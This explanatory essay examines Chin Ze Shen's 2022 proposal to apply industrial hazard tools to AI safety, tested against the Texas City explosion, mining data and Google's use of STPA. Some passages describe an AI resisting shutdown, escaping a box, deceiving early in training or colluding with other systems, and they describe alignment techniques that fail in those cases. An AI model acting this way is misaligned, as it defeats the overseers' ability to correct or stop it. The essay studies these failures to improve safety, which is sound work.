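# Chin Ze Shen's 2022 proposal to treat AI safety as an engineering safety problem

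## What the post proposed and what it assumed

*What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* is an essay by Chin Ze Shen, a reservoir engineer from the oil and gas industry. He published it on 20 August 2022 on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. Chin asked whether the methods that engineering industries use to prevent accidents could also help make AI safe, and his answer was a guarded yes. He expected the methods to raise more questions than they answered, and he thought most of those questions were common sense, but he suggested that a tool or workflow that reliably made developers ask them might be worth having.

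Engineering industries deal mostly with known dangers, such as leaking gas or a worn-out pump, and have routine procedures for controlling them. AI safety is a younger field, and much of it works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, because such a capable system could do enormous damage if it pursued the wrong goal. Chin defined AI safety as ensuring that the deployment of AI does not lead to catastrophic consequences, which is a demanding standard for methods developed to manage industrial hazards. The definition is close to one by the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes.

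Chin described conventional industrial tools of the kind that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises. People sometimes link the post with Leveson and her hazard analysis method, STPA, but it cites neither.

### Chin and the Refine programme

Chin worked as a reservoir engineer for over a decade. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile page, *Chin Ze Shen*, describes that work as uncertainty analysis, forecasting and risk management for safety-critical operations. But in the post he said he was "only slightly familiar" with technical safety, and only in the upstream part of the industry, which finds and extracts oil and gas. He therefore wrote about the tools as an engineer from a safety-conscious business, and a safety specialist might have described them differently.

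He wrote the post at Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers that the AI safety company Conjecture ran from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making body. Refine focused on conceptual research, which relies more on argument and theory than on experiment. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, newcomers found this field hard to enter, and the available mentoring was concentrated in a few existing lines of research. Refine offered a little teaching and a lot of feedback on participants' own ideas, hoping to produce more researchers, and more varied ones. As an oil and gas engineer, he suited this aim well. Conjecture said in *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, that it had no plans for a second cohort, partly because running the programme properly would take more effort and partly because another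 training programme, SERI MATS, was already doing well at bringing in researchers.

Chin later became a research affiliate at Oxford and a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, which turns research on AI into draft text for technical standards. He has said on LessWrong, under the username zeshen, that the lab came out of a team at the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, and would probably not exist without it. In 2024 the lab published a catalogue of the sources of risk in general-purpose AI systems and measures for managing them.

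The 2022 post belongs to a much earlier stage. It presents what Chin had after two weeks at Refine, the first spent on readings and exercises about how research works and the second on his own ideas. He offered it as at least a "productive mistake", a phrase common at Refine that came from Adam Shimi, who ran the programme. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) wrote that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but believed the field was making progress. He argued that research seldom advances by one clearly correct insight and often advances when people build on ideas that look unpromising. His example was Copernicus, whose sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than the Ptolemaic system it eventually replaced. A productive mistake is a proposal that is probably wrong as it stands but teaches people something when they work it through.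 The standard is generous, since a proposal can meet it and still fail as a way of making AI safe, but it does require somebody to work the proposal through.

### Hazard, risk and mitigation

Chin used "technical safety" as a loose name for the way engineering industries handle safety, which he summed up as effective risk management. Most of the post depends on three definitions.

A hazard is any object, situation or behaviour that could cause harm, meaning injury, ill health, or damage to property or the environment. Loose cables across a floor are a hazard because someone may trip over them. A risk is the likelihood of harm from an identified hazard. A corroded gas pipe, for example, carries a high risk of a dangerous release. A mitigation is any action that makes a bad consequence less severe, such as using a fire extinguisher once a fire has started. Measures that stop the fire from starting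 are preventive. Chin called both kinds barriers, following industrial usage.

The definition of risk is awkward because it mentions only likelihood, whereas the risk matrix Chin presents later ranks risks by both likelihood and severity, which is the more usual sense. More important for AI, the definition requires that somebody already know about the hazard. This excludes little on a gas plant, because engineers have a long record of what goes wrong with gas plants. A new kind of AI system has no such record, and under this definition a danger that nobody has thought of gets no score at all, rather than a low one.

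### The argument in four steps

Chin did not lay out his argument formally, but it runs as follows.

Engineering safety aims to reduce dangerous risks to "a reasonably low level", not to prevent every accident. It starts with small things, on the principle that fewer near-misses will mean fewer minor accidents and in time fewer major ones. The oil industry, for example, uses gas detectors even though they sometimes fail. This premise is useful in AI safety, where people often discuss proposals as if each had to solve the whole problem.

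The industry's tools reduce risk by finding hazards and putting barriers around them. Chin knew of no single framework that all branches of engineering share. He described a collection of tools, from hazard identification studies to a ranking of control methods, and suggested using several together so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. He likewise thought that every current AI safety proposal is fallible, but that each might add another barrier between a dangerous system and a catastrophe.

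Chin next used a list of questions to argue that AI development has hazards that developers can examine in a comparable way. What do the developers know and not know about the model? What access will it have to the outside world? If it starts to behave dangerously, is there an off switch, and how likely is the switch to work? If the developers train it on more data, does that data contain new hazards?

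This is the weakest step, because Chin supported it only with parallels. He did not report trying any of the tools on an AI system, and he conceded that applying them "may seem forced". A question can also make sense in both fields but be answerable in only one. Engineers can open and close a shutdown valve thousands of times and count the failures, but in 2022 nobody had a comparable way to estimate how often an off switch would fail on an AI far more capable than any that existed.

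Chin concluded from these steps that such a workflow could protect AI systems against human negligence, which is a much narrower claim than the title suggests. Negligence means failing to look for a danger that people could have seen, and a compulsory list of questions is a sensible remedy for it. The post has no remedy for a developer who asks every question on the list and still cannot tell what goals a model has acquired.

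### Slow takeoff and bounded problems

Chin limited his proposal to a slow takeoff, in which AI progress is gradual enough for people to learn from accidents. In his scenario, AI systems are never fully aligned. Eventually, one is powerful enough to do a great deal but too weak to wipe everyone out at once. Its goals fail to carry over properly from training to the real world, and people die. More accidents follow, each worse than the last, but people have time between them to study what happened and improve the next system.

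The alternative is what LessWrong writers call "FOOM", in which the first AGI improves itself repeatedly and quickly becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. Chin said that his concepts might not apply there. His method depends on learning from small accidents, and in this scenario there may be none before the catastrophe.

His later remarks suggest that he came to find the gradual course more likely. In a comment from no later than May 2024, zeshen recalled that self-improving AI had seemed plausible and frightening a few years before. He wrote that it had not arrived and that improvement had followed an "extremely predictable" trend that depended on data and computing power, so he lowered his estimate of the chance of disaster. His judgement rests on the record up to that spring and addresses only part of the 2022 assumption, because progress can be predictable and still too fast to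 leave much time to learn from one accident before the next.

The other limit is that engineers developed these tools for what Chin called concrete, bounded problems. Someone assessing a gas pipe, for example, can list the ways it may fail and work out how far the gas could spread. Chin regarded AI safety as unbounded, and he thought the tools might be relevant only to "fairly predictable tool AIs", which carry out a task when someone asks, and not to powerful agents that pursue goals and choose their own actions. Read literally, this would exclude most of the problem, since the catastrophes in his definition of AI safety come chiefly from agents. The post does not keep strictly to this limit, because his scenario features a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

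He added that the engineering approach might keep people from thinking about the hard part of the problem. His post from a week earlier, on 13 August, about his difficulty in understanding alignment makes this concern clearer. He had read the standard introductions and still could not see why a misaligned AI would kill everyone, when that was only one of countless things it might do. He attributed this partly to his work in oil and gas, where he had learned to look for specific failures, estimate their probabilities and limit the damage from each, so he kept looking for a specific failure he could picture. He had also been imagining a superintelligent AI as a very powerful tool.

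Chin changed his mind when he pictured the AI as an agent that tries hard to get what it wants. Such an agent might behave well towards humans because training had taught it to recognise them and respond in a certain way, without really understanding what a person is. Some time after its release, it might find that people are in the way of its goals and remove them like any other obstacle. On this view, the hard part is giving the agent values and an understanding of people close enough to ours that it would care about not destroying us. Chin was still "highly uncertain" that he had fully understood the problem.

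The two posts are slightly odd together, because in the first Chin suspected that his engineering habits had hidden the problem from him, and a week later he proposed those habits as a contribution to solving it. The positions are compatible if engineering tools are for the dangers that people can list and some other kind of research is for the rest, which is roughly what he proposes once his caveats are included.

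### An earlier proposal and the response

The nearest precedent that Chin cited is Dan Hendrycks's *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), though he mentioned it only for its cover image, which shows the Swiss cheese model. In that model, each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, was concerned that AI was advancing quickly while the more speculative kind of alignment research could not absorb many new people. Safety research that also made AI more capable could absorb them, but not safely. *Pragmatic AI Safety* therefore proposed an additional line of research that would draw on what the machine learning community already knew about solving technical problems, avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect, and treat safety as a matter of organisations and incentives as well as algorithms. Its attention to organisations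 and incentives is what most resembles Chin's proposal. The two differ mainly in audience, since Hendrycks had in mind a research programme for scientists and Chin had in mind procedures for whoever builds and changes a system.

Few people took up Chin's suggestion. The post scored 33 points and drew four comments on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's *Refine* topic page lists it with a score of 18 and no comments. This response was middling by the programme's standards. Two other participants published posts on the same day. On LessWrong, Tamsin Leake's got 50 points and eight comments, and Paul Bricman's got 25 points and two comments.

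The longest comment came from a reader who had been trying to persuade people that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough letting AI improve itself on existing hardware was improbable but still a serious threat. The reader liked the risk matrix because they could point to its square for improbable but intolerable events. The first use anyone found for Chin's tools was therefore to support an argument about a scenario he had set aside. The reader also expected a moment when developers could set off runaway self-improvement but held back because they had not solved alignment. That pause might last seconds or a couple of years, and the reader wanted to lengthen it by having every AI research group test new models in a secure, isolated environment before release.

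One commenter only thanked Chin. Another thought the models were good for external risks and raised an internal one, that a very powerful AI might torture simulated beings inside itself to understand emotions. The remaining commenter had found no way to build perfect safety without severely limiting new capabilities, and thought the second-best option was to be good at reacting to problems. This commenter enjoyed seeing the diagrams applied to AI, but linked to an article in which a safety blogger called the risk matrix a myth.

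## The post's tools tested on AI

### The safety pyramid

The safety pyramid comes from Herbert Heinrich, who analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents in the 1930s. He concluded that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Chin thought the exact numbers were unimportant and relied only on the inference from near-misses to major accidents. He did not apply the pyramid to AI directly, but his slow-takeoff scenario depends on it, because small accidents help only if people can learn something from them about a later, larger one.

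The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City shows the danger of that inference. On 23 March, operators restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed and escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery's very low injury rate gave BP a misleading picture of its explosion risk. In July 2004 the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive, yet leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's leadership considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

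Injury rates mostly reflect falls and similar accidents, which have little in common with an explosion. But the refinery had also had near-misses that were relevant to an explosion. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same vent system, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. A pyramid built from those events would have given a warning, so Texas City is evidence against treating minor injuries as a sign of coming disasters, but not against learning from near-misses.

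Heinrich's ratio has a weak basis. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, his original files no longer exist, and the safety writer Fred Manuele noted that Heinrich revised the figures in later editions without explanation. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) offers a better test. It uses US mining records from 2000 to 2012 to check whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for 27,466 mines. After adjusting for hours worked, the researchers found that each extra permanently disabling injury raised the probability of a fatal accident the following year by 37%, and each extra near-miss raised it by 2%. Lesser injuries made no statistically significant difference. Without that adjustment,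 every category predicted deaths, partly because busier mines have more accidents of all kinds. The figures formed a proper pyramid only when the researchers graded severity by days of work lost.

Near-misses predicted deaths and minor injuries did not, probably because mines have to report only certain near-misses, most of them dangerous events. Roof falls made up 73% of the reported near-misses. Handling materials, by contrast, caused about a third of the injuries that led to lost working days but was not among the ten most common causes of death. Although near-misses predicted deaths, the data cannot establish that reducing near-misses at a mine would have reduced its deaths.

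AI developers would therefore need to choose carefully which small failures to count. A falling rate of rude or mistaken answers from a chatbot resembles a falling injury rate, and may be little help in predicting whether a more capable system would deceive its operators. A model's attempts to get round a safeguard during testing are closer to the leaks at Texas City. But nobody can check the choice of failures as Yorio and Moore did, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

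### Finding and ranking hazards

In a hazard identification study, or HazID, a team uses guide words such as "severe weather" to work through categories of danger. It lists causes and consequences, ranks the hazards and assigns someone to each action. Chin compared this to a "training story", in which a developer describes the algorithm that training should produce and explains why training would produce it. Either exercise can identify only the problems its participants think of. In 1993, the Texas City refinery used a similar guide-word method to study a unit that later exploded, and it reviewed the study in 1998 and 2003. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the team failed all three times to adequately identify the consequences of overfilling the unit's tower. AI developers without a comparable record of past accidents are likely to miss more hazards.

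The team ranks the hazards it has found on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, and first addresses those that are both likely and severe. For AI, Chin asked only how likely and how serious a model's possible failures would be, and did not fill in a grid.

A risk matrix would be harder to fill in than it looks. Suppose that one cell covers events that have a 1 to 10% chance of happening each year and would kill 10 to 100 people. Expected deaths within that cell range from 0.1 a year (0.01 × 10) to 10 a year (0.1 × 100), so two risks with the same rating could differ a hundredfold.

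Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, called this "range compression" and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of this, which involves two fuel-leak hazards. Cox's most serious finding is that when the likelier events are the milder ones, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

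A risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high. A hazard with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low. Multiplying the scores gives 0.035 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so the lower-rated hazard is four times as large. This matters for AI because the catastrophes people fear are severe and, on many estimates, unlikely, while everyday failures are common and mild.

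The severity scale is also a problem. If the top category is open-ended, such as "one or more deaths", an accident that kills one worker gets the same rating as human extinction. Developers could add categories, but if each level were ten times worse than the last, they would need about ten levels to go from one death to the whole human population. They would also need probabilities for events that have never happened. Cox noted that people have to rate uncertain consequences subjectively, and that two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

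The commenter who liked the matrix had a more modest use for it, showing that "improbable doesn't mean safe". Cox's criticism doesn't affect this use, which requires only that likelihood and severity are separate questions. The matrix illustrates that point well, but it is a poor way to decide which of two dangers to work on next.

### The bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram has the top event, the moment when a hazard is released, at its centre, with the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive barriers are placed between the threats and the event, and mitigations between the event and the consequences. Chin's questions about an off switch in *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* came from this diagram. He also asked whether "boxing" an AI, or severely limiting its contact with the outside world, has merit. He worked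 out a fuller example in a follow-up post in October 2022.

In that example, the hazard is misalignment, which Chin mostly took to mean that a model has learned the wrong goal, which becomes apparent in conditions unlike its training. The threats are optimization (how hard the AI pushes the world towards its goal) and influence (how much of the world it can affect). The top event is roughly the point at which a harmful AI is in use.

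Chin considered possible barriers and described how most of them could fail. To restrain optimization, developers might build a "satisficer", which aims for a set target, such as a million paperclips in a month, and then stops. But maximizing may still be the easiest way for it to be sure of reaching the target. A "quantilizer" picks at random from, say, the best 10% of its available actions, but it is hard to find a percentage that keeps it both useful and safe. To restrain influence, developers could box the AI, although people might let it out or it might hack its way out. They could also decline to release it, which is hard once they have spent the money to build it. On the right of the diagram, an off switch would limit the damage, but Chin expected a strong AI to resist shutdown because it could not achieve its goals afterwards. He said that none of the measures would work against a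 strong AGI.

The example does not quite fit the bow-tie diagram. In an ordinary bow-tie, each threat can release the hazard without the others, as either corrosion or a collision can rupture a pipe. Chin argued that a catastrophe from a misaligned agent needs misalignment, optimization and influence together. He compared a misaligned AI that has great influence but is not trying to do anything to a deactivated nuclear bomb. If he was right, completely removing either optimization or influence would be enough to prevent the catastrophe, whereas an ordinary bow-tie requires blocking every threat. Chin thought this was probably impossible in practice, because people will keep building strong AIs as long as weak ones are less useful.

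The three ingredients are still a useful checklist for a particular system. Chin judged the language models of 2022 fairly harmless, partly because they only produced text for a human reader, but he noted that developers might connect them to systems with more direct influence, which is now common. A model connected this way needs a new diagram, even if its training is the same.

Chin conceded that a bow-tie assumes simple linear causes, and he worried about how people would use it. If developers had to meet a safety measure before releasing a model, they would probably focus on meeting the measure instead of making the model safe. A compulsory safety section in research papers might become "meaningless babble". Developers who had met every requirement might also conclude that their system was safe and stop looking for dangers outside the framework. He countered that safety rules in many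 industries lead to box-ticking but still save lives.

Texas City shows that the worry is realistic. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff there ticked off critical startup steps they had not completed and marked an outdated startup procedure as current. Later changes in the industry give Chin's reply some support. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that, in a review twenty years after the explosion, the Board credited the industry with safer placement of trailers, a standard on worker fatigue and better tracking of safety performance. These changes in practice don't show how many lives were saved, and the Board was partly describing the results of its own recommendations.

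### The Swiss cheese model

Chin concluded from the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of defence is imperfect, that enough highly effective barriers can bring the probability of catastrophe very close to zero. The layers he suggested included tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, quantilizers, and training that stops language models from describing injuries.

The conclusion depends on whether the barriers fail independently. If four barriers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all four fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 cases. If a single cause defeats all four in 2% of cases, each barrier can still have an overall failure rate of 10%, so testing the barriers one at a time would show no difference. But the chance that all four fail would be about 2%, which is 200 times higher, and adding a fifth barrier with the same weakness would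 barely reduce it.

The Texas City tower had this problem. Its level gauge was wrongly calibrated and showed the liquid falling while the tower overfilled. A separate high-level alarm did not sound because its parts were worn, and operators could not check the level by eye because the sight glass was dirty. Poor maintenance and testing had probably disabled all three apparent barriers.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether alignment techniques have a similar weakness. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. One is that developers may not adopt a technique that makes their systems less capable. A technique may also fail if AI capabilities are very high or increase suddenly, if deception emerges early in training, if AI systems collude, or if judging work is not much easier than doing it. The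 other two conditions are a model generalising from its safety training in a dangerous way and "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability growth, early deception, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, bad generalisation |
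| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI does the rating, guided by written principles | Capability growth, early deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, bad generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Capability growth, early deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, bad generalisation |
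| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Cost; capability growth and collusion unclear |
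| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results | Cost, bad generalisation |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation take few resources to use, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer who combined them would have much less protection than one might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since debate may expose early deception and representation engineering addresses most of the weaknesses that debate leaves. But both remain vulnerable to bad generalisation, as does every technique in the table except Scientist AI, and no one has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Adding one barrier can even weaken another, because using representation engineering in training might teach a model to deceive more effectively.

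Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They reasoned about each technique from the existing literature and did not measure how often any two fail together, so their work provides no figure to replace the 2% above. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their summary, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the seven techniques.

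Even so, the analysis improves on Chin's suggestion that each proposal may add another barrier. A fairly unreliable technique that fails when the others work can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails along with the others. The arithmetic also treats the hazard as something like leaking gas, which does not search for holes in the barriers.

### Change management and the hierarchy of controls

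Change management requires a team from several disciplines to review any change to a system before it is made, since new equipment may overload a structure or block an escape route. Chin suggested asking similar questions when developers make a model larger or train it on new data. Of the seven tools, this one probably fits AI most naturally, because developers change their models constantly. But engineers can compare a change with a plant's design limits, and a model has no equivalent limits on its behaviour. Reviewers would have had little reason to expect that training on insecure code would cause broad misbehaviour, so a review would need to lead to new tests as well as discussion. People also have to follow the procedure. Texas City had one that covered occupied buildings, yet a trailer stood beside the unit without the required authorisation, and all the deaths occurred in or near such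 trailers.

The hierarchy of controls ranks ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective: eliminating it, substituting something less dangerous, changing the equipment's design, changing how people work, and giving them protective equipment. Chin's example for AI was dishonesty. If developers cannot eliminate it from a model, they might look for ways to extract information that the model contains but does not output. The ranking is sensible, but the better options often cost more. In 2004 the managers at Texas City chose to rely where possible on "more people-dependent and operational controls" instead of new hardware, and acknowledged that this saved capital while increasing some risks. AI developers may face a similar temptation, because the two techniques that Dung and Mai consider least prone to failure, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are also the ones they expect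 to reduce capability the most.

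## Leveson's systems safety and its use on AI

### Root causes and reliability

Most of the tools in Chin's post treat an accident as a chain of events that a well-placed barrier could have broken. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson argues that this view is too narrow for modern systems and leads engineers to look for a single root cause and to confuse reliability with safety.

An investigator who works backwards along a chain of events has to stop somewhere and call that point the root cause. Leveson thinks the choice depends more on the investigator than on the accident, and that investigators usually blame a worker who did something unexpected. One accident report she quotes found no clear reason why staff had taken 31 minutes to respond to a gas alarm, then mentioned that earlier alarms had come from minor leaks that needed no evacuation. Leveson pointed out that those earlier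 alarms explained the delay. Telling staff to take alarms more seriously would do little good while most alarms were still for minor problems.

The 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965 in Colombia is a more complicated case. The pilots had clearance to fly towards a navigation point called Rozo, which their paper charts listed as R. When one pilot entered R in the flight computer, it displayed a list that did not include Rozo, and the pilot chose the first entry. The plane turned and hit a mountain. The official report blamed the pilots, but Leveson also blamed the mismatch between the charts and the computer, which would still have been there for the next crew.

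Reliability means that a part meets its specification, and safety means that the system as a whole does not cause harm. Engineers can improve one and worsen the other. A water tank made of stronger material is less likely to burst, but if it holds water at much higher pressure, a burst will do far more damage.

A system can also cause a loss when every part meets its specification. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signal, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements.

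Leveson and Thomas also object to calculating safety from the failure rates of separate parts, because software and people do not fail at random as worn components do. The maker of one airliner battery estimated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. In one incident, the malfunction also cut power to the smoke-clearing system, which was a barrier against that hazard. Leveson and Thomas consider the Swiss cheese model essentially another version of the chain-of-events model, so their criticism applies to most of what Chin proposed.

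### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. In this model, an accident occurs when nothing adequately controls how the parts of a system behave together. STAMP has three components.

A safety constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy, such as aircraft staying a minimum distance apart. A hierarchy of controllers enforces these constraints, with each controller sending commands down and receiving feedback from below. For example, air traffic controllers instruct pilots, who command the automatic systems that work the brakes. The hierarchy also includes managers and regulators, and being near the top does not guarantee obedience from those below.

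The last component is the process model, a controller's picture of whatever it controls, such as a person's beliefs or a few values stored in a program. Many accidents happen because this picture is wrong, as when the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened.

Feedback keeps a controller's picture of the system accurate, and missing feedback can look like a faulty component. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real plane's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Adding the movement to the software was a better solution than buying stronger pedals.

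### STPA on a medical-advice chatbot

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this model to look for dangers before an accident. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives medical advice, and its release team can replace a faulty update with the previous version.

The analysts begin with the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned will not accept. Here, the loss is that a user is injured or dies after following the chatbot's advice. The analysts then name the hazards, which STPA defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. This definition is narrower than Chin's "anything that could cause harm". Here, the hazard is that the chatbot is giving users dangerous advice about doses. Some users will check with a pharmacist and avoid harm, but the company cannot rely on that. The analysts reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which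 is that the chatbot must not give such advice. They can add that if it does, the company must find out and stop it before anyone is hurt.

The second stage is to draw the control loops. The release team is a controller, the chatbot is what it controls, and "withdraw the update" is one of the team's commands. The team gets feedback from user ratings and reports of technical errors. It uses this feedback to form a process model, such as "the new version is working well", and has a rule for acting on that model, such as withdrawing any update that makes ratings fall sharply. A full diagram would also include the managers above the team and the doctors who check samples of the chatbot's answers.

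In the third stage of STPA, the analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. They call such a command an unsafe control action, and there are four kinds.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The team does not give it | The team leaves the update in service while the chatbot is giving dangerous advice about doses |
| The team gives it in the wrong circumstances | The team withdraws an update that had corrected a dangerous error in the previous version |
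| The team gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team withdraws the update two weeks after the dangerous advice began |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The team ends the withdrawal before anyone has repaired the update |

The last kind applies only to commands that continue over time, so the example treats a withdrawal as lasting until the team ends it. If "withdraw" and "restore" were separate commands, restoring the update too early would be a timing mistake. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but an analysis can still be incomplete because people have to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous.

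The final stage is to look for causes. For example, the team might fail to withdraw a dangerous update because the update made the chatbot's answers shorter and more confident, which users liked, so the ratings went up. The doctors found dangerous doses in their monthly sample, but they reported to the department that writes the medical content. The release team saw only the good ratings and left the update in place. No part of the system failed, since the ratings were accurate, the doctors did their job and the team could have withdrawn the update at any time. The company needs to send the doctors' findings to the release team, and probably more often than once a month.

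A bow-tie diagram would probably miss this. It would show "withdraw the update" as a mitigation on the right, and reviewers would ask whether it worked. A drill in which the team restored the old version in ten minutes might well satisfy them. The diagram does not show what information the team needs before it can act, and it does not prompt anyone to ask when a withdrawal would itself be dangerous. An experienced analyst might raise both points anyway, but STPA requires analysts to ask about them for every command.

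### STPA at Google

Google has used STPA on its own software since 2020. In *STPA for Software Systems*, its engineers Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) analysed a decision much like the one in the example, asking why an engineer might not return a faulty service to its previous version. Two teams might share responsibility for alerts, with each expecting the other to respond. An engineer might blame the errors on unusual traffic. Or the old version might be unable to restart because someone had shut down another service that the new version no longer needed. A successful drill before that shutdown would have wrongly suggested that the old version could still be restored.

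An outage at Google in 2021 shows how a sensible safeguard can fail without feedback. Falzone and Treynor Sloss, both of Google, describe it in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, which USENIX, a computing association, published in December 2024. One of Google's programs reduces the computing resources reserved for services that do not use them all. It received a figure that was too low for a critical service and, working as designed, scheduled a large cut to that service's resources. Google delayed such cuts by several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice of this one.

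This seems to be a common weakness. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most developers design a system's commands thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback.

Engineers have also used STPA to find problems before they caused harm. Klein and colleagues applied it to a system that adds road closures to Google Maps. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list, not with the map itself. If a closure failed to reach the map once, the system would treat it as already added and never retry. The engineers found the flaw at the design stage. They estimated that dealing with it then took 26 engineer-hours, and that it would have taken months if it had reached users.

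The best-known figures come from Google's pilot study. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but the claim about incidents is a judgement made in hindsight, and the figures don't compare the method with another given the same time. They also come from a company that was promoting the method. Later results are also favourable. USENIX's article reports hundreds of dangerous scenarios, found in analyses that each took some engineer-weeks.

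Getting people to use STPA has been harder. When Google offered a three-day workshop, registration filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Holthaus adds that most attendees did not go on to try the method on their own systems. Google has still kept using it. USENIX's *STPA for Software Workshop*, from March 2026, lists an instructor who had spent five years applying STPA and a related accident-investigation method to dozens of Google's systems. The method may depend heavily on a few such specialists, which would matter to an AI company that wanted every development team to use it.

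### Shah's and Chin's doubts

Google's engineers knew what their programs were supposed to do and could read the code, but neither is fully true for people working with a large neural network. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed Leveson's book in 2020, thought her approach would be useful for dealing with the effects of AI on society. People could work out which institutions should control a danger and then derive constraints for AI systems, such as a duty to report potentially important new technologies to a committee. He thought AI governance researchers were already doing something similar under other names.

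Shah expected less benefit for alignment, because a neural network is fairly unitary and STAMP needs a hierarchy. He accepted that networks have some internal levels, as in an image classifier whose early layers detect edges and later ones detect dogs' faces. But researchers had no good language for describing such levels in advanced systems and no way to control the middle ones.

The chatbot example partly supports him. STPA can explain why the release team left a dangerous update in service, but not why training produced a model that recommends dangerous doses. His objection is weaker for the system around the model, which may include filters, monitors, human reviewers and tools the model can use. These parts do form a hierarchy, and companies now use many models within such systems.

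Chin was more sceptical in his comment on Shah's review, posted under the name zeshen. The comment probably dates from late 2022, since he had received the book from Conjecture after taking a course on machine learning safety. He thought most engineering safety concepts did not apply to alignment, partly because an AGI would probably pursue its goals without human involvement. He also wrote, "I highly doubt an AGI can be bounded by constraints."

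This is a serious doubt about safety, but a weaker objection to STPA as a method of analysis. A constraint in STAMP is a requirement, and analysts can write one down without assuming that anyone can enforce it. If they find that no controller could make an AGI satisfy a constraint, perhaps because the AGI could act on the controllers themselves, they have learned something important, but they still need a solution from elsewhere.

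Chin also questioned Leveson's claim that her methods are superior to conventional ones such as HAZOP, a guide-word study of how a process might deviate from its design. He noted that the oil and gas industry takes safety very seriously and had not really adopted STPA, and he suspected that her criticisms applied only to very outdated practices. Leveson and Thomas, however, write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, while taking less time and money. For evidence they refer readers to presentations at workshops on their own methods, which is weak support for so broad a claim.

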